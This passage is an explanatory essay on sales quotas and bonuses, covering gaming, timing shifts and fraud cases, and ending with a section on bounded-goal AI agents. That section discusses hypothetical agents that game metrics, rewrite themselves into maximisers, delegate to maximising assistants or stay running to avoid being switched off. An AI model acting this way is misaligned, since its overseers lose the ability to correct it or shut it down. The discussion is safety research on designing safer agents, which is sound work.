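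An unreachable reward sometimes, but not always, leads people to put their effort into other useful work. *When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going?* (2026) describes a six-week field experiment in a large company's live-chat customer service. Each agent handled several randomly assigned cases at once, and the company offered a bonus for resolving difficult ones. Average customer satisfaction on the difficult cases rose by 5.8%, but on the very hardest, where agents were least likely to earn the bonus, it fell by 24.3%. Satisfaction with easy cases, which earned no bonus, rose by 8.5%. The agents seem to have neglected cases they didn't expect to resolve in favour of ones they could. At the drug company, by contrast, a salesperson who gave up on the bonus had no other rewarded task to turn to.

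A second rewarded target can also draw effort away from the first. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) reports a randomised trial at 294 car dealerships. A manufacturer paid each dealer separate monthly bonuses for two groups of models. It paid some dealers in advance and took the money back if they missed the target, hoping that fear of a loss would make them sell more. These dealers sold about 2.3 fewer cars a month than expected, although the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.086).

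The decline came from the models with the smaller bonus. For the other models, average sales hardly changed, but dealers became less likely to finish just short of the target. Some apparently sold enough extra to reach it, while others gave up and turned to the models with the smaller bonus. A larger bonus for reaching a fixed target therefore changed where dealers put their effort without increasing total sales.

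### When a bonus beats a commission

A ceiling seems only to reduce sales, and at the drug company it probably did. But a pay plan can combine bonuses with commissions. Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2014), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, estimated a model of how a sales force responded to such a plan and found that bonuses raised productivity among all types of salespeople. Quarterly bonuses helped weaker performers keep pace with their annual quotas, and commissions on sales beyond the quota kept the best performers productive after they had reached it.

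These overachievement commissions prevent the lost sales by rewarding salespeople for selling beyond the quota. They should also draw salespeople away from unmeasured work again, because each extra sale earns them money. A firm that adds them gives up the period after the quota is met when its staff can do other work without losing pay.

Schöttner has a theory of when a bonus helps. In the simplest version, a salesperson meets one customer in each of two periods and decides each time whether to work hard. The firm wants hard work both times but sees only the total number of sales. The difficulty of motivating the salesperson in a given period depends on the burden of working hard divided by how much that raises the chance of a sale. This ratio is R₁ in the first period and R₂ in the second.

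If R₂ is at least as large as R₁, the cheapest plan is a pure commission of R₂ per sale. A bonus for two sales would not motivate a salesperson who failed with the first customer, which is when motivation matters most. If R₁ is larger, the firm should keep the commission of R₂ and add a bonus of (R₁ − R₂)/μ for selling to both customers, where μ is the chance that hard work produces a sale in the second period.

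Suppose R₁ is $100, R₂ is $60 and μ is one-half. The firm should pay a commission of $60 per sale plus an $80 bonus for making two, so the salesperson earns $60 for one sale and $200 for two. A pure commission would have to be $100 per sale to motivate the first effort, which also comes to $200 for two sales. Combining a lower commission with a bonus still provides enough motivation, and it saves the firm $40 whenever the salesperson makes exactly one sale.

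The conclusion also depends on whether the firm observes sales in each period. If it does, a pure commission is among the cheapest plans only when R₁ and R₂ are equal. When they differ, the firm can pay less by rewarding early and late sales differently. *Optimal sales force compensation* (Kräkel and Schöttner, 2016) drops the assumption that the firm always wants hard work. It finds that fixed salaries are best when the revenue from a sale is small compared with the cost of effort, quota bonuses when it is moderate, and commissions when it is large.

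In Schöttner's model, the firm cares only about sales, and salespeople have no other work to neglect. The argument for a bonus there is that it motivates them for less money. The multitask problem provides almost the reverse argument, that a bonus stops motivating people to sell once they reach the target, so they can turn to their other work.

On the unadjusted averages, the commission plan brought in 10% more sales per salesperson but led to 2.15 fewer doctor visits a day, or about 140 fewer over a quarter of 65 working days. The bonus plan was better for the drug company only if those visits were worth more than the profit on the extra sales, after allowing for the difference in incentive pay and the cost of the timing games. Kishore and colleagues recommend commissions where salespeople have few other duties and bonuses where they have many, but they had no measure of what a doctor visit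 was worth.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another option for firms that can divide the work. The firm gives the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone else, with weak incentives. For example, a drug company could pay commission to the people who visit pharmacies and a salary to those who visit doctors.

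## How do people game a target that has a ceiling?

Suppose a salesperson earns a $2,500 bonus for selling ten copiers in a quarter and nothing extra for selling more. This plan removes the reward for selling without limit, but it puts the whole bonus on the tenth sale. If the firm makes $1,000 on each copier, the tenth is worth two and a half times as much to the salesperson as to the firm.

People can reach a quota without working harder. Suppose a salesperson earns a bonus for each quarter with at least ten copier sales, and expects to sell nine this quarter and eleven the next. Getting one customer to order early makes it ten in each quarter, which earns two bonuses instead of one. If that customer wants $900 off for signing early, the firm loses $900 and pays a second bonus for the same twenty copiers. The salesperson could also persuade the manager to lower the quota to nine, or invent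 a tenth customer. With only four copiers sold and a week left in the quarter, it makes sense for the salesperson to stop trying.

### Moving sales from one period to another

Firms end their financial years in different months, so a researcher can separate the effect of bonus timing from that of Christmas or summer. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their financial year and less at the start, beyond ordinary seasonal variation. An earlier version, Oyer (1995), in *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, reported that many industries also charge much lower prices towards the end of the financial year, but that price cuts can't explain the whole pattern.

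Oyer had sales totals for whole firms and did not see the contracts. A strong December and a weak January could mean that salespeople moved orders, or that they worked hard before the deadline and rested after it.

Individual sales records from a Fortune 500 maker of office equipment suggest that extra effort can matter more than moving sales from one month to another. Between 1999 and 2001, its 2,570 salespeople could earn commissions, three quarterly bonuses each year and a larger bonus for the full year. Sales per person were about $62,000 above the usual level in December and only about $6,300 below it in January, so salespeople can have moved only a small part of December's gain forward from January. Even at the edge of the margin of error, January's fall was about a fifth of December's rise. No clear dip followed the smaller rises at the ends of the other quarters.

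An analysis of team averages from the same firm first gave the opposite answer, with a January fall larger than the December rise. It had treated every other month as normal, even though quarterly bonuses also raised sales in March, June and September. This made the December rise look too small and the January fall too large. Oyer's totals could have the same problem.

Nobody measured how hard the salespeople worked, so greater effort is an inference from the absence of a dip in January. Orders moved up from March would not have caused a January dip either.

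Still, there are good reasons to expect these salespeople to shift the timing of orders less than those at the drug company, who held back orders after earning their bonus. Office equipment is expensive, and customers seem to buy it when their own budgets allow. Independent resellers, who had no quarterly bonuses, saw a similar rush at the end of each quarter. Managers met each salesperson at least once a month to review possible sales, so they would probably have noticed a delayed order. Unlike the drug company's bonus plan, the contract kept paying commission beyond the annual quota, at a higher rate, so salespeople who reached the quota had a reason to keep selling. Oyer's earlier paper compared industries and reached a compatible conclusion, that all salespeople can vary their effort but only some can influence when customers buy.

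### Giving away price to close on time

A salesperson who can't move an order by persuasion may be able to move it with a discount. The best estimate of what this costs comes from a pay plan without a ceiling. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied a leading seller of business software that paid an accelerating commission, a percentage that rose with a salesperson's total sales.

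Suppose such a plan pays 5% on the first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. Two deals of $350,000 earn $35,000 in commission if they close in separate quarters and $45,000 if they close in the same one. A salesperson who takes $35,000 off the second deal to close it in the same quarter as the first still earns $6,500 more than if the deals had closed separately. The firm loses $41,500, which is the discount plus the extra commission.

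Kwak's *The Cost of Comp Plans* describes data on nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average deal size of around $350,000. For each deal, Larkin worked out how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and how much extra discount went with that incentive. The mispricing cost the firm 6–8% of its revenue.

That figure is evidence about uneven pay schedules, not ceilings, so it doesn't show how much a quota bonus costs. A quota bonus also tempts salespeople to change when deals close, because one sale can be worth far more in one quarter than in another. But someone having a good quarter on an accelerating commission wants to move more deals into that quarter, while someone who has already earned a fixed bonus wants to delay them until a later one.

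### Giving up and choosing easy sales

How hard people work for a bonus depends on how close they are to the quota. Suppose a salesperson can sell at most one machine a month and earns a bonus for selling two in a quarter. Effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance of a sale that month. The burden of effort is half its square, and the bonus is worth 0.8 on the same scale. The best effort each month then equals how much a sale would raise the salesperson's expected payoff. Working backwards from the last month gives these figures.

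| Machines sold so far | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0 |
| One | – | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Two | – | – | 0 |

In the last month, the salesperson either works harder than at any other time or doesn't work at all. A bad start makes the salesperson work less as early as the second month.

Shorter periods should help with this, because one bad week can't spoil the next. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* (Chung and Narayandas, 2017) describes an experiment at a Swedish electronics chain with about 350 salespeople. The chain paid a commission of 0.27% to 2%, depending on a person's average sales per hour. Each rate applied to everything the person had sold in the period, so pay jumped at each threshold. For someone working 180 hours a month, increasing average sales from just under $250 an hour to $250 raised the commission from about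 $675 to $900.

In May 2015, most stores began calculating the average each day instead of each month. Five stores with 26 salespeople kept the monthly calculation for comparison. Sales per hour rose by 10% in the stores that switched and by 9% in those that didn't, so the change made little difference to the overall average.

The daily quota had larger effects on particular groups of salespeople. In the published version of *The Effects of Quota Frequency*, Chung, Narayandas and Chang (2021) estimate that it raised sales by 11.7% among the least productive quarter of salespeople and cut them by 8.1% among the most productive quarter. In the 2017 draft, the gain was 18% and the loss was a statistically insignificant 3%, so the estimates depend a good deal on the method of analysis.

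Weaker salespeople gained most in the second half of the month, when some would previously have given up. The best salespeople turned to cheaper goods, and the average price of what they sold fell by about 5% in the draft's estimates. Selling a cheap headset is a fairly safe way to raise the day's total, while an hour spent explaining an expensive tablet may end without a sale. Chung and Narayandas also think that strong salespeople gave up on days that began badly, since a good afternoon no longer counted towards a monthly average, but they had no hourly sales figures to confirm this.

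The share of sales that customers returned fell from 6.5% to 6.2% in the stores that switched to daily quotas, and rose from 5.2% to 5.4% in the others. Chung and Narayandas attribute the fall to the cheaper goods. Managers had feared that daily quotas would lead to pushy selling and more returns, especially as the chain didn't reduce anyone's commission for returned goods. The experiment had only one month of data and five comparison stores, so it can't establish what would happen once people had more time to learn the new plan.

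### Working on the target instead of the work

People whose bonus depends on beating a target have a reason to get the target set low. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that tying pay to budgets or targets destroys value twice, because managers and their subordinates lie when they set the targets and then game the results. The lying does harm even if everyone later works honestly, because the firm needs unbiased forecasts to coordinate its departments. If the sales team expects to sell 100 machines but forecasts 80, a factory that plans production around the forecast will be short of parts.

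People's results can also affect their future targets. Under the ratchet effect, an employer raises the target after a good period, which gives workers a reason to avoid doing too well. Suppose the copier firm adds one to next quarter's quota whenever someone sells twelve. The eleventh copier then earns the salesperson nothing extra, and the twelfth makes the next bonus harder to earn. In 1912, Frederick Winslow Taylor described workers who held back output. More recently, Leone, Misra and Zimmerman found that a Fortune 500 firm raised quotas after good results more readily than it lowered them after bad ones.

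When a firm raises a quota, the people subject to it know the firm is watching and can change what it learns. Simon's house seller, by contrast, can raise the acceptance price without changing what buyers offer.

Managers who set other people's targets often have quotas themselves. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior*, examined 7,492 sales managers and their 61,092 direct subordinates at 244 firms, using records from an online service that calculates sales pay. Nearly four times as many people beat their quota by up to 5% as missed it by up to 5%. That pattern alone doesn't prove gaming, since people may work hardest when they are close to their quota.

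Benson looked for cases where a manager's interest differed from the firm's. A manager's quota usually depends on the team's total sales, and a new recruit typically takes six to twelve months to become fully productive. A manager close to the annual quota therefore has a reason to keep a weak salesperson until the year ends, even if the firm would do better to hire someone else.

In the last quarter of the year, turnover was 5.6% among weak salespeople whose sales would decide whether their manager reached the quota. It was 18.6% where the manager would miss the quota regardless and 22.2% where the manager would reach it regardless. The raw gap probably exaggerates the effect, because people with higher sales are more likely to decide the outcome and less likely to lose their jobs. After allowing for how close the manager and the subordinate were to their quotas, Benson estimates that managers'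 interest in their own quotas reduced last-quarter turnover among weak salespeople by 15%. About a fifth of the departures missing from that quarter took place in the first month of the new year, and the rest didn't happen.

Managers near their own quota were also more likely to lower a subordinate's, which brings a discouraged salesperson back within reach of a bonus. Benson attributes 13% of the downward adjustments in the tenth and eleventh months of the year to managers pursuing their own quotas. Some reductions are fair, for example when a salesperson has lost a big customer through bad luck, and firms let managers decide because head office can't easily tell bad luck from poor work.

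### Faking the result

When people can't meet a target by moving or discounting sales, some report sales that didn't happen. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, set its branch staff sales goals for accounts and other products, and tied bonuses to them. In September 2016, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank $100 million, and other authorities added $85 million. According to the bank's analysis, employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers might not have authorised. In 2017, the bank raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts over a longer period. Some employees had briefly moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over five years.

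An investigation for the bank's independent directors blamed the sales goals and the pressure to meet them. Managers called some of these goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Employees who fell short risked losing their jobs as well as their bonuses, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the bonuses. But it does show that a ceiling helps little when the score counts accounts opened and employees can open false ones with almost no effort.

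Small falsehoods near a threshold can be just as useful. US airlines count a flight as late only if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule. Benson cites research by Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, who found that airlines misreported delays around that mark, especially where staff had a bonus for punctuality. Reporting a 16-minute delay as 14 minutes makes a late flight count as on time, whereas taking two minutes off a 40-minute delay doesn't change how the flight is counted.

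### The four-hour limit in English hospitals

Hospitals face similar thresholds. In the early 2000s, the British government told English hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Hospitals had to do this for 98% of patients from 2004 and for 95% from 2010. A wait of three hours and 59 minutes counted as a success and any wait over four hours as a failure, so once a patient had waited more than four hours, the target gave the hospital no further reason to hurry.

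Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how hospitals gamed the four-hour limit. Officials assessed waiting times during a week in March 2003 that hospitals knew about in advance, and some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations for that week. Some patients had to wait outside in ambulances until the hospital was confident it could deal with them within four hours.

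Later research is much more favorable to the target than those stories are. Many patients leave emergency departments just before the four-hour mark. The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used this spike to estimate what waits would have been without the target. They concluded that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, which raised costs, but the economists' analysis suggested that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra care.

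The spike resembles the cluster of salespeople just above their quotas, but much of it seems to reflect real improvement. A firm gains little when an order arrives a week earlier, while a sick patient can gain a great deal from treatment half an hour sooner. Telling whether people are gaming a threshold therefore requires both counting how many finish just on the right side of it and measuring the true value of what they did to get there.

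### What the remedies can do and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to remove the threshold. Management And Accounting Web summarises a 2001 article in which Jensen proposed a linear bonus, which rises at the same rate at every level of performance and doesn't depend on any budget. Managers then have no reason to argue for a low target, and they earn nothing extra by moving a sale to another quarter.

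But linear pay also removes the ceiling, so it loses the protection that the drug company's bonus gave to doctor visits once people had reached their quota. It also does little to stop faking, since every invented sale earns a commission. Benson's theoretical model implies that even a very small linear share of the gains would get managers to replace weak staff when they should, but Benson notes that such plans are very rare. Firms value quotas because they focus pay on the extra sales that take effort and make clear what counts as acceptable performance. Kwak suspects that experienced software salespeople would see any new plan as an attempt to cut their pay.

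A compromise is to make pay rise gradually near the target and level off once the target is met. The copier firm could pay $625 for each machine from the seventh to the tenth, and nothing for any after that. Ten copiers would still earn $2,500, but inventing the tenth sale would bring in $625 instead of $2,500. Moving a sale from a quarter with eleven to a quarter with nine would also gain only $625. However, more people would now have a reason to cheat, though a smaller one. Someone who has sold seven copiers could gain by inventing an eighth sale, which would have earned nothing under the original plan. Salespeople could also gain by moving sales between slow quarters, since two quarters with six sales each earn nothing, while quarters with five and seven earn $625.

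Using several thresholds serves a similar purpose, and evidence from a large Chinese insurer suggests that such a plan can be profitable despite the gaming. In *Non-linear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits*, Freeman, Huang and Li (2021) studied a January 2015 reform that raised both the sales thresholds and the bonuses for new agents. Under the new plan, an agent in the first three months received a bonus of 600 yuan for earning 500 yuan in life insurance commission, with further steps at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 yuan and a maximum bonus of 3,500 yuan.

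Life insurance commission rose by between 38.5% and 53.7%, depending on how long agents had been with the firm. It hardly changed among agents in their 13th to 18th months, whom the plan didn't cover. Agents gamed the thresholds, and many ended the month just above one. They also sold less of other kinds of insurance, which offset about 15% of the gain. Contracts that customers or the firm later cancelled came to about 27% of the extra life insurance commission before cancellations. Freeman and colleagues still estimate a large net benefit, with 63% of it going to the firm. Agents also became less likely to leave.

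This is good evidence that gaming need not outweigh the benefits of a bonus. It is weaker evidence for using several thresholds, because the old plan already had them and the reform raised the bonuses at the same time. The main sales estimates cover only the first three months, but customers pay premiums for three to twenty years and could cancel unsuitable policies long after the study ended.

The insurer's checks may be the more useful lesson. A separate department screened new customers and could demand a medical examination or cancel a sale. The firm normally paid agents only after dealing with cancelled contracts, so an invented customer earned them nothing. Prices were standard, so agents couldn't offer discounts to reach a threshold. Other firms could copy these rules, but they would have to pay for extra staff, and their salespeople couldn't offer discounts even when they made sense.

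Checks work less well when they rely on what salespeople report. Some of Benson's interviewees described colleagues who misstated a deal's progress so that managers wouldn't interfere with its timing. Benson also cites findings that close monitoring can make employees less willing to help the organisation in ways that nobody rewards.

Measuring hospitals in unannounced weeks would prevent some gaming, because a hospital couldn't bring in extra staff just for the week that counts, though it would have to be ready all year. An unpredictable closing date would make it harder for salespeople to move orders from one sales period to another. Benson notes that salespeople should, in theory, game a quota less when they're unsure how far they are from it, but that pay-plan designers generally avoid this uncertainty because it harms morale and weakens incentives. Salespeople have less reason to make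 a sale if they can't tell whether it will count.

A firm can stop the ratchet by promising not to raise a target after people beat it, but it may then keep paying bonuses for easy results if the market grows or the first target was too low. It could instead tie the target to something salespeople can't influence, such as exchange rates, or compare them with colleagues doing the same job. Comparing colleagues gives them a reason not to help one another. If the firm lowers targets that prove too hard, people who expect a reduction may hold back sales early in the year to get one.

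The length of the quota period involves a similar trade-off. Doug Chung, who worked on the Swedish experiment, now recommends matching quota periods to how long sales take. Blumberg writes in *For Sales Quota Periods, One Size Doesn’t Fit All* that firms with many high performers do better with longer periods. Shorter periods keep weaker salespeople from giving up but also create more deadlines to game.

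The ceiling already stops endless pursuit, so none of these remedies is needed for that. A salesperson who has sold ten copiers has no reason to invent an eleventh customer, whereas one on commission would earn more from every invented customer. The ceiling therefore limits how much each person gains by faking, but the number of people with a reason to fake depends largely on how high the target is. Few people need to cheat if nearly everyone can reach the target through honest work. Wells Fargo, however, set goals that its own managers expected half of the regions to miss.

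## Would an AI with a goal it can fully meet stay moderate?

At the drug company, salespeople who had earned their bonus stopped seeking orders and went to see doctors. People who design AI agents hope for something similar from a bounded goal, which an agent can fully meet and gains nothing by exceeding. An agent told to make ten paperclips, instead of as many as it can, seems to have no reason to seize the world's steel, because an eleventh paperclip would not raise its score.

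The salespeople also had families, other duties and limited willingness to work. An artificial agent might have only the goal its designers gave it, so any moderation would have to come from that goal or from how the agent chooses its actions.

### Buying a little more certainty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the best-known objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips, and it has apparently made them. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* summarise Bostrom's argument that the agent always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping, because it could have miscounted or its camera could be faulty. Bostrom fears that such an agent would keep turning resources into checking equipment, to humanity's detriment.

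The objection applies to an agent that maximises the probability of having met its goal. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure it has met its goal, and each recount halves the remaining doubt. The first recount adds 0.05 percentage points of certainty and the second adds 0.025. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if recounting has no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop.

The same thing happens with the thousand sales plans, ten of which score 200 by gaming the metric but are worth −1,000. Suppose the final score follows a bell curve centered on the predicted score, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a target of 90 and nothing otherwise. The best ordinary plans, with a predicted score of 98, reach the target 79% of the time, while a gaming plan practically always does. The agent therefore picks a gaming plan, even though the extra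 110 points earn it nothing.

Lowering the target doesn't help. With a target of 50, a plan with a predicted score of 98 fails less than once in a million tries, but a plan that games the metric is even less likely to fail, so the agent picks that one.

One remedy is to let the agent accept less than full certainty. If it picks at random among plans with at least a 75% chance of reaching 50, only 2.3% of the acceptable plans are gaming plans, and the average true value is 52.4. Demanding more certainty has much the same effect as raising the target. If the agent requires 99.99% certainty, it can accept only plans with predicted scores of 88 or more. Gaming plans then make up 8.3% of the acceptable plans, and the average true value falls to about 2.

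Another remedy is to penalize further checking. In the paperclip example, if each recount subtracts one hundred-thousandth of the goal's value from the agent's score, the agent stops after six. *Superintelligence 12* suggests short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, both of which give the agent less reason to build infrastructure first. Readers of the notes add limits on energy and computing time. But the penalty has to cover everything people care about. An agent penalized for using electricity but not for taking up other people's time might ask the whole town to count paperclips.

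One reader proposes telling the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argues that an agent unable to understand this condition could hardly understand "make ten paperclips" either. That seems right, but Bostrom's worry is that an agent can know what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it, so the condition helps only if the makers can build it into that goal.

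The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a reason to doubt that agents would take such extreme measures. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, an agent that cared about anything besides paperclips would lose something by converting a city into equipment for recounting them. So Bostrom's objection is weaker against an agent with many goals than against one with a single goal, provided that the other goals carry enough weight.

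### Does a satisficer have any reason to remain one?

A satisficer stops at good enough, so it doesn't pursue tiny further gains. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argues that such an agent might not remain a satisficer. Armstrong's satisficer can stop once its expected score reaches a set level. If the level is nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten.

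Suppose a satisficer can rewrite its own program. A satisficer sometimes passes up the option with the highest expected score, so a maximiser's expected score would be at least as high. If the satisficer has a plan that would reach its target, turning itself into a maximiser would therefore reach the target too. Rewriting itself is easier when the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong allows one exception, for cases where other agents punish maximisers.

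The satisficer can get the same result by delegating. A salesperson may find it less work to tell an assistant to get the highest score possible than to look for a plan that reaches 50. The assistant picks a plan that games the metric and scores 200, which passes, and the firm is as badly off as if the salesperson had been a maximiser. One commenter on Armstrong's post considers this the real problem, because an assistant built to maximise may carry on after the satisficer's goal has been met.

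Another commenter, BruceyB, describes a case where a satisficer has to change to reach its target. Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the nine, so she expects (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is too few. As a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the coin is tossed. She wouldn't need to if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, but she would have to choose the same strategy a maximiser would.

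Armstrong's title overstates the general result. Outside special cases like Sally's, the argument shows only that a satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable, not that it would prefer to. In the comments, Armstrong agrees that a satisficer is indifferent between options that pass and needs some way to break ties. An agent that picks the option that takes the least effort is at risk whenever rewriting itself or delegating is easy. An agent that favours familiar methods is much safer, but the tie-breaker then provides most of the safety.

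Several commenters would cap the score itself, so that ten paperclips count as nine. Sally then expects 8.5 whatever she does and has no reason to change. The cap also rules out absurd long shots, such as a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. That gamble yields an expected ten paperclips, which would satisfy Armstrong's agent, but it is worth almost nothing under the cap. Armstrong replies that an agent with a capped score is simply a maximiser with a bounded goal. Bostrom's argument therefore still applies to it, although Armstrong's does not.

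Another suggestion in the comments is to add an upper limit, so that the agent succeeds only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. Turning into a maximiser would then overshoot that range, so the agent has a reason not to do it.

### When most of the acceptable options keep the agent running

A satisficer that never rewrites itself could still resist being switched off if most ways to reach its target require it to keep running. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extending a 2021 theorem by Turner and others that covered only reward-maximising agents.

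Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments. A maximiser survives under four of them and dies under the two that make death worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. Under the two assignments that make death worth 0, Pac-Man always survives. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits both meet the threshold, so he is as likely to survive as to die.

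Turner and Tadepalli call a way of choosing retargetable if, whenever it favours a smaller set of outcomes, a change in its goal can make it favour a larger set instead. If the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one, as the two fruits are two copies of the single death, then for any goal, at least *n* times as many of its reshuffled versions favour the larger set as the smaller one. This result holds for maximising, minimising, satisficing and taking the best of several random draws. It also holds for picking at random from the top fraction of equally weighted options, which is one form of quantilizing, but not for a Pac-Man that always goes left.

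"Power" here means keeping many options open. A machine that is off has only one future, so staying on counts as seeking power.

In the Pac-Man example, the maximiser and the satisficer both survive two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six assignments. A player that ignores the values and picks an outcome at random survives just as often, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. So satisficing gives no special protection against this tendency, but the theorem doesn't show that a satisficer is trying to survive.

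The most doubtful assumption is that every way of shuffling the goal's values among outcomes matters equally. Developers don't assign values to outcomes by shuffling them. Thorstad makes this point against the 2021 theorem, arguing that what an agent would do with shuffled values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has. He expects many of his objections to apply to the theorem's successors.

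Thorstad also imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either designers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case counting states isn't a good guide to behaviour. Thorstad adds that even if agents do tend to keep their options open, it doesn't follow that they would disempower humanity to do so.

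Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build such an agent. They are concerned because useful AI has to be retargetable, since people want to use it for many different tasks. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player explores a temple. A weak learning algorithm never leaves the first room, whatever reward its designers choose, while a better explorer can learn to go wherever the reward is.

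An agent with a bounded goal is more likely to choose a plan that requires it to stay on if the task is long. Almost any honest plan for reaching a quarterly sales target needs the agent to run for three months, so an agent picking among plans that work will nearly always pick one in which nobody turns it off. If the task takes ten minutes, far fewer of the acceptable plans depend on what happens afterwards.

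### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) develops the suggestion of an upper limit further with aspiration-based agents. The user gives such an agent a range, called an aspiration, and the agent acts so that its expected total falls within that range, which makes overshooting as much a failure as falling short.

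Suppose a sales agent has two weeks and the aspiration is an expected total of 58 to 62 orders. In the first week it can make phone calls, visit customers or run a discount campaign. In the second week it can bring in anything from 10 to 40 orders.

| First week | Orders that week | Possible total after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 20 | 30–60 |
| Visits | 30 | 40–70 |
| Discount campaign | 70 | 80–110 |

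The agent first works backwards to find the possible totals in the last column. It then picks a candidate for the first week by any method its designers like. If the candidate is visits, the whole range of 58 to 62 is still possible, so the agent makes the visits and aims for 28 to 32 orders in the second week.

If the candidate is the discount campaign, the agent can't get a total as low as 62. The nearest range of the same width is 80 to 84, which is 22 too high. The agent therefore looks for a second action whose range is too low. With phone calls, the nearest range is 56 to 60, which is 2 too low. If the agent runs the campaign with probability 1/12 and makes calls with probability 11/12, the two errors cancel out, and the expected total is between 58 and 62. The algorithm gives the freely chosen candidate the highest probability that the aspiration allows.

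After acting, the agent observes the result and carries the aspiration forward. Suppose the visits bring in either 20 or 40 orders, with equal chances. The agent aims for about 30 in the second week in both cases, so its two-week total is about 50 or 70. These totals average 60, as the user asked, but neither is in the range. Dima and colleagues prove that an agent following their method meets every feasible aspiration on average.

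The method can also handle several measures at once. For example, an aspiration could be to buy ten apples or oranges in total for no more than €1 each. The ranges then become shapes in several dimensions, which the algorithm approximates with simpler shapes to keep the computation manageable.

This design avoids many of the earlier designs' problems. The agent gets no reward for extra certainty, so it gains nothing by continuing to recount, and the upper limit gives it a reason not to become a maximiser. But an agent that hits the target average can still be unsafe. Here are three ways to get an expected dashboard score between 50 and 51 from the thousand sales plans.

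| Method | Expected score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a plan that scores 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pick a plan that scores 0 three times in four, and a gaming plan otherwise | 50 | −250 |
| Pick any plan at random, out of habit | 50.5 | 38.5 |

All three meet the aspiration, so the agent needs some other way to choose between them. Dima and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because designers can use it to make the agent safer. They suggest that the agent could prefer actions that make the total less variable, or ones close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar work. It could also avoid situations with a high "disordering potential", where it could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned or tried to. This last criterion is loosely related to power-seeking.

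The criteria sometimes conflict. In the sales example, the low-variability criterion favours a plan that scores 50 and rules out the mixture with gaming plans. The criterion of staying close to habit favours the random pick, which yields a gaming plan 1% of the time. Dima and colleagues advise against pushing any of these criteria to its limit, since each is also a proxy. They would combine the criteria into a penalty and make actions with a higher penalty less likely rather than impossible.

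The guarantee also requires the agent to have a correct model of its environment, with a finite number of states that never repeat. To find the range of possible totals for a single measure, the algorithm must work out how to minimise and maximise that measure, even though the agent isn't trying to do either. The paper's numerical experiments measured how quickly the method finds the reference plans it needs, not whether the safety criteria prevent harm. Preliminary results suggest that an agent could learn to use the method for one measure without being given a model.

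### Agents that could reset their own needs

All these arguments assume an agent that pursues its goal competently, but a learning agent may never become competent. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with a homeostatic reward, which is given for relieving needs that build up over time, as eating relieves hunger. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have proposed such bounded goals as safer than open-ended ones, along with gridworld benchmarks for testing agents on them.

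Metoyer's agents had three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. The agent's "drive" was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent's reward was the drop in its drive, so a rise gave a negative reward.

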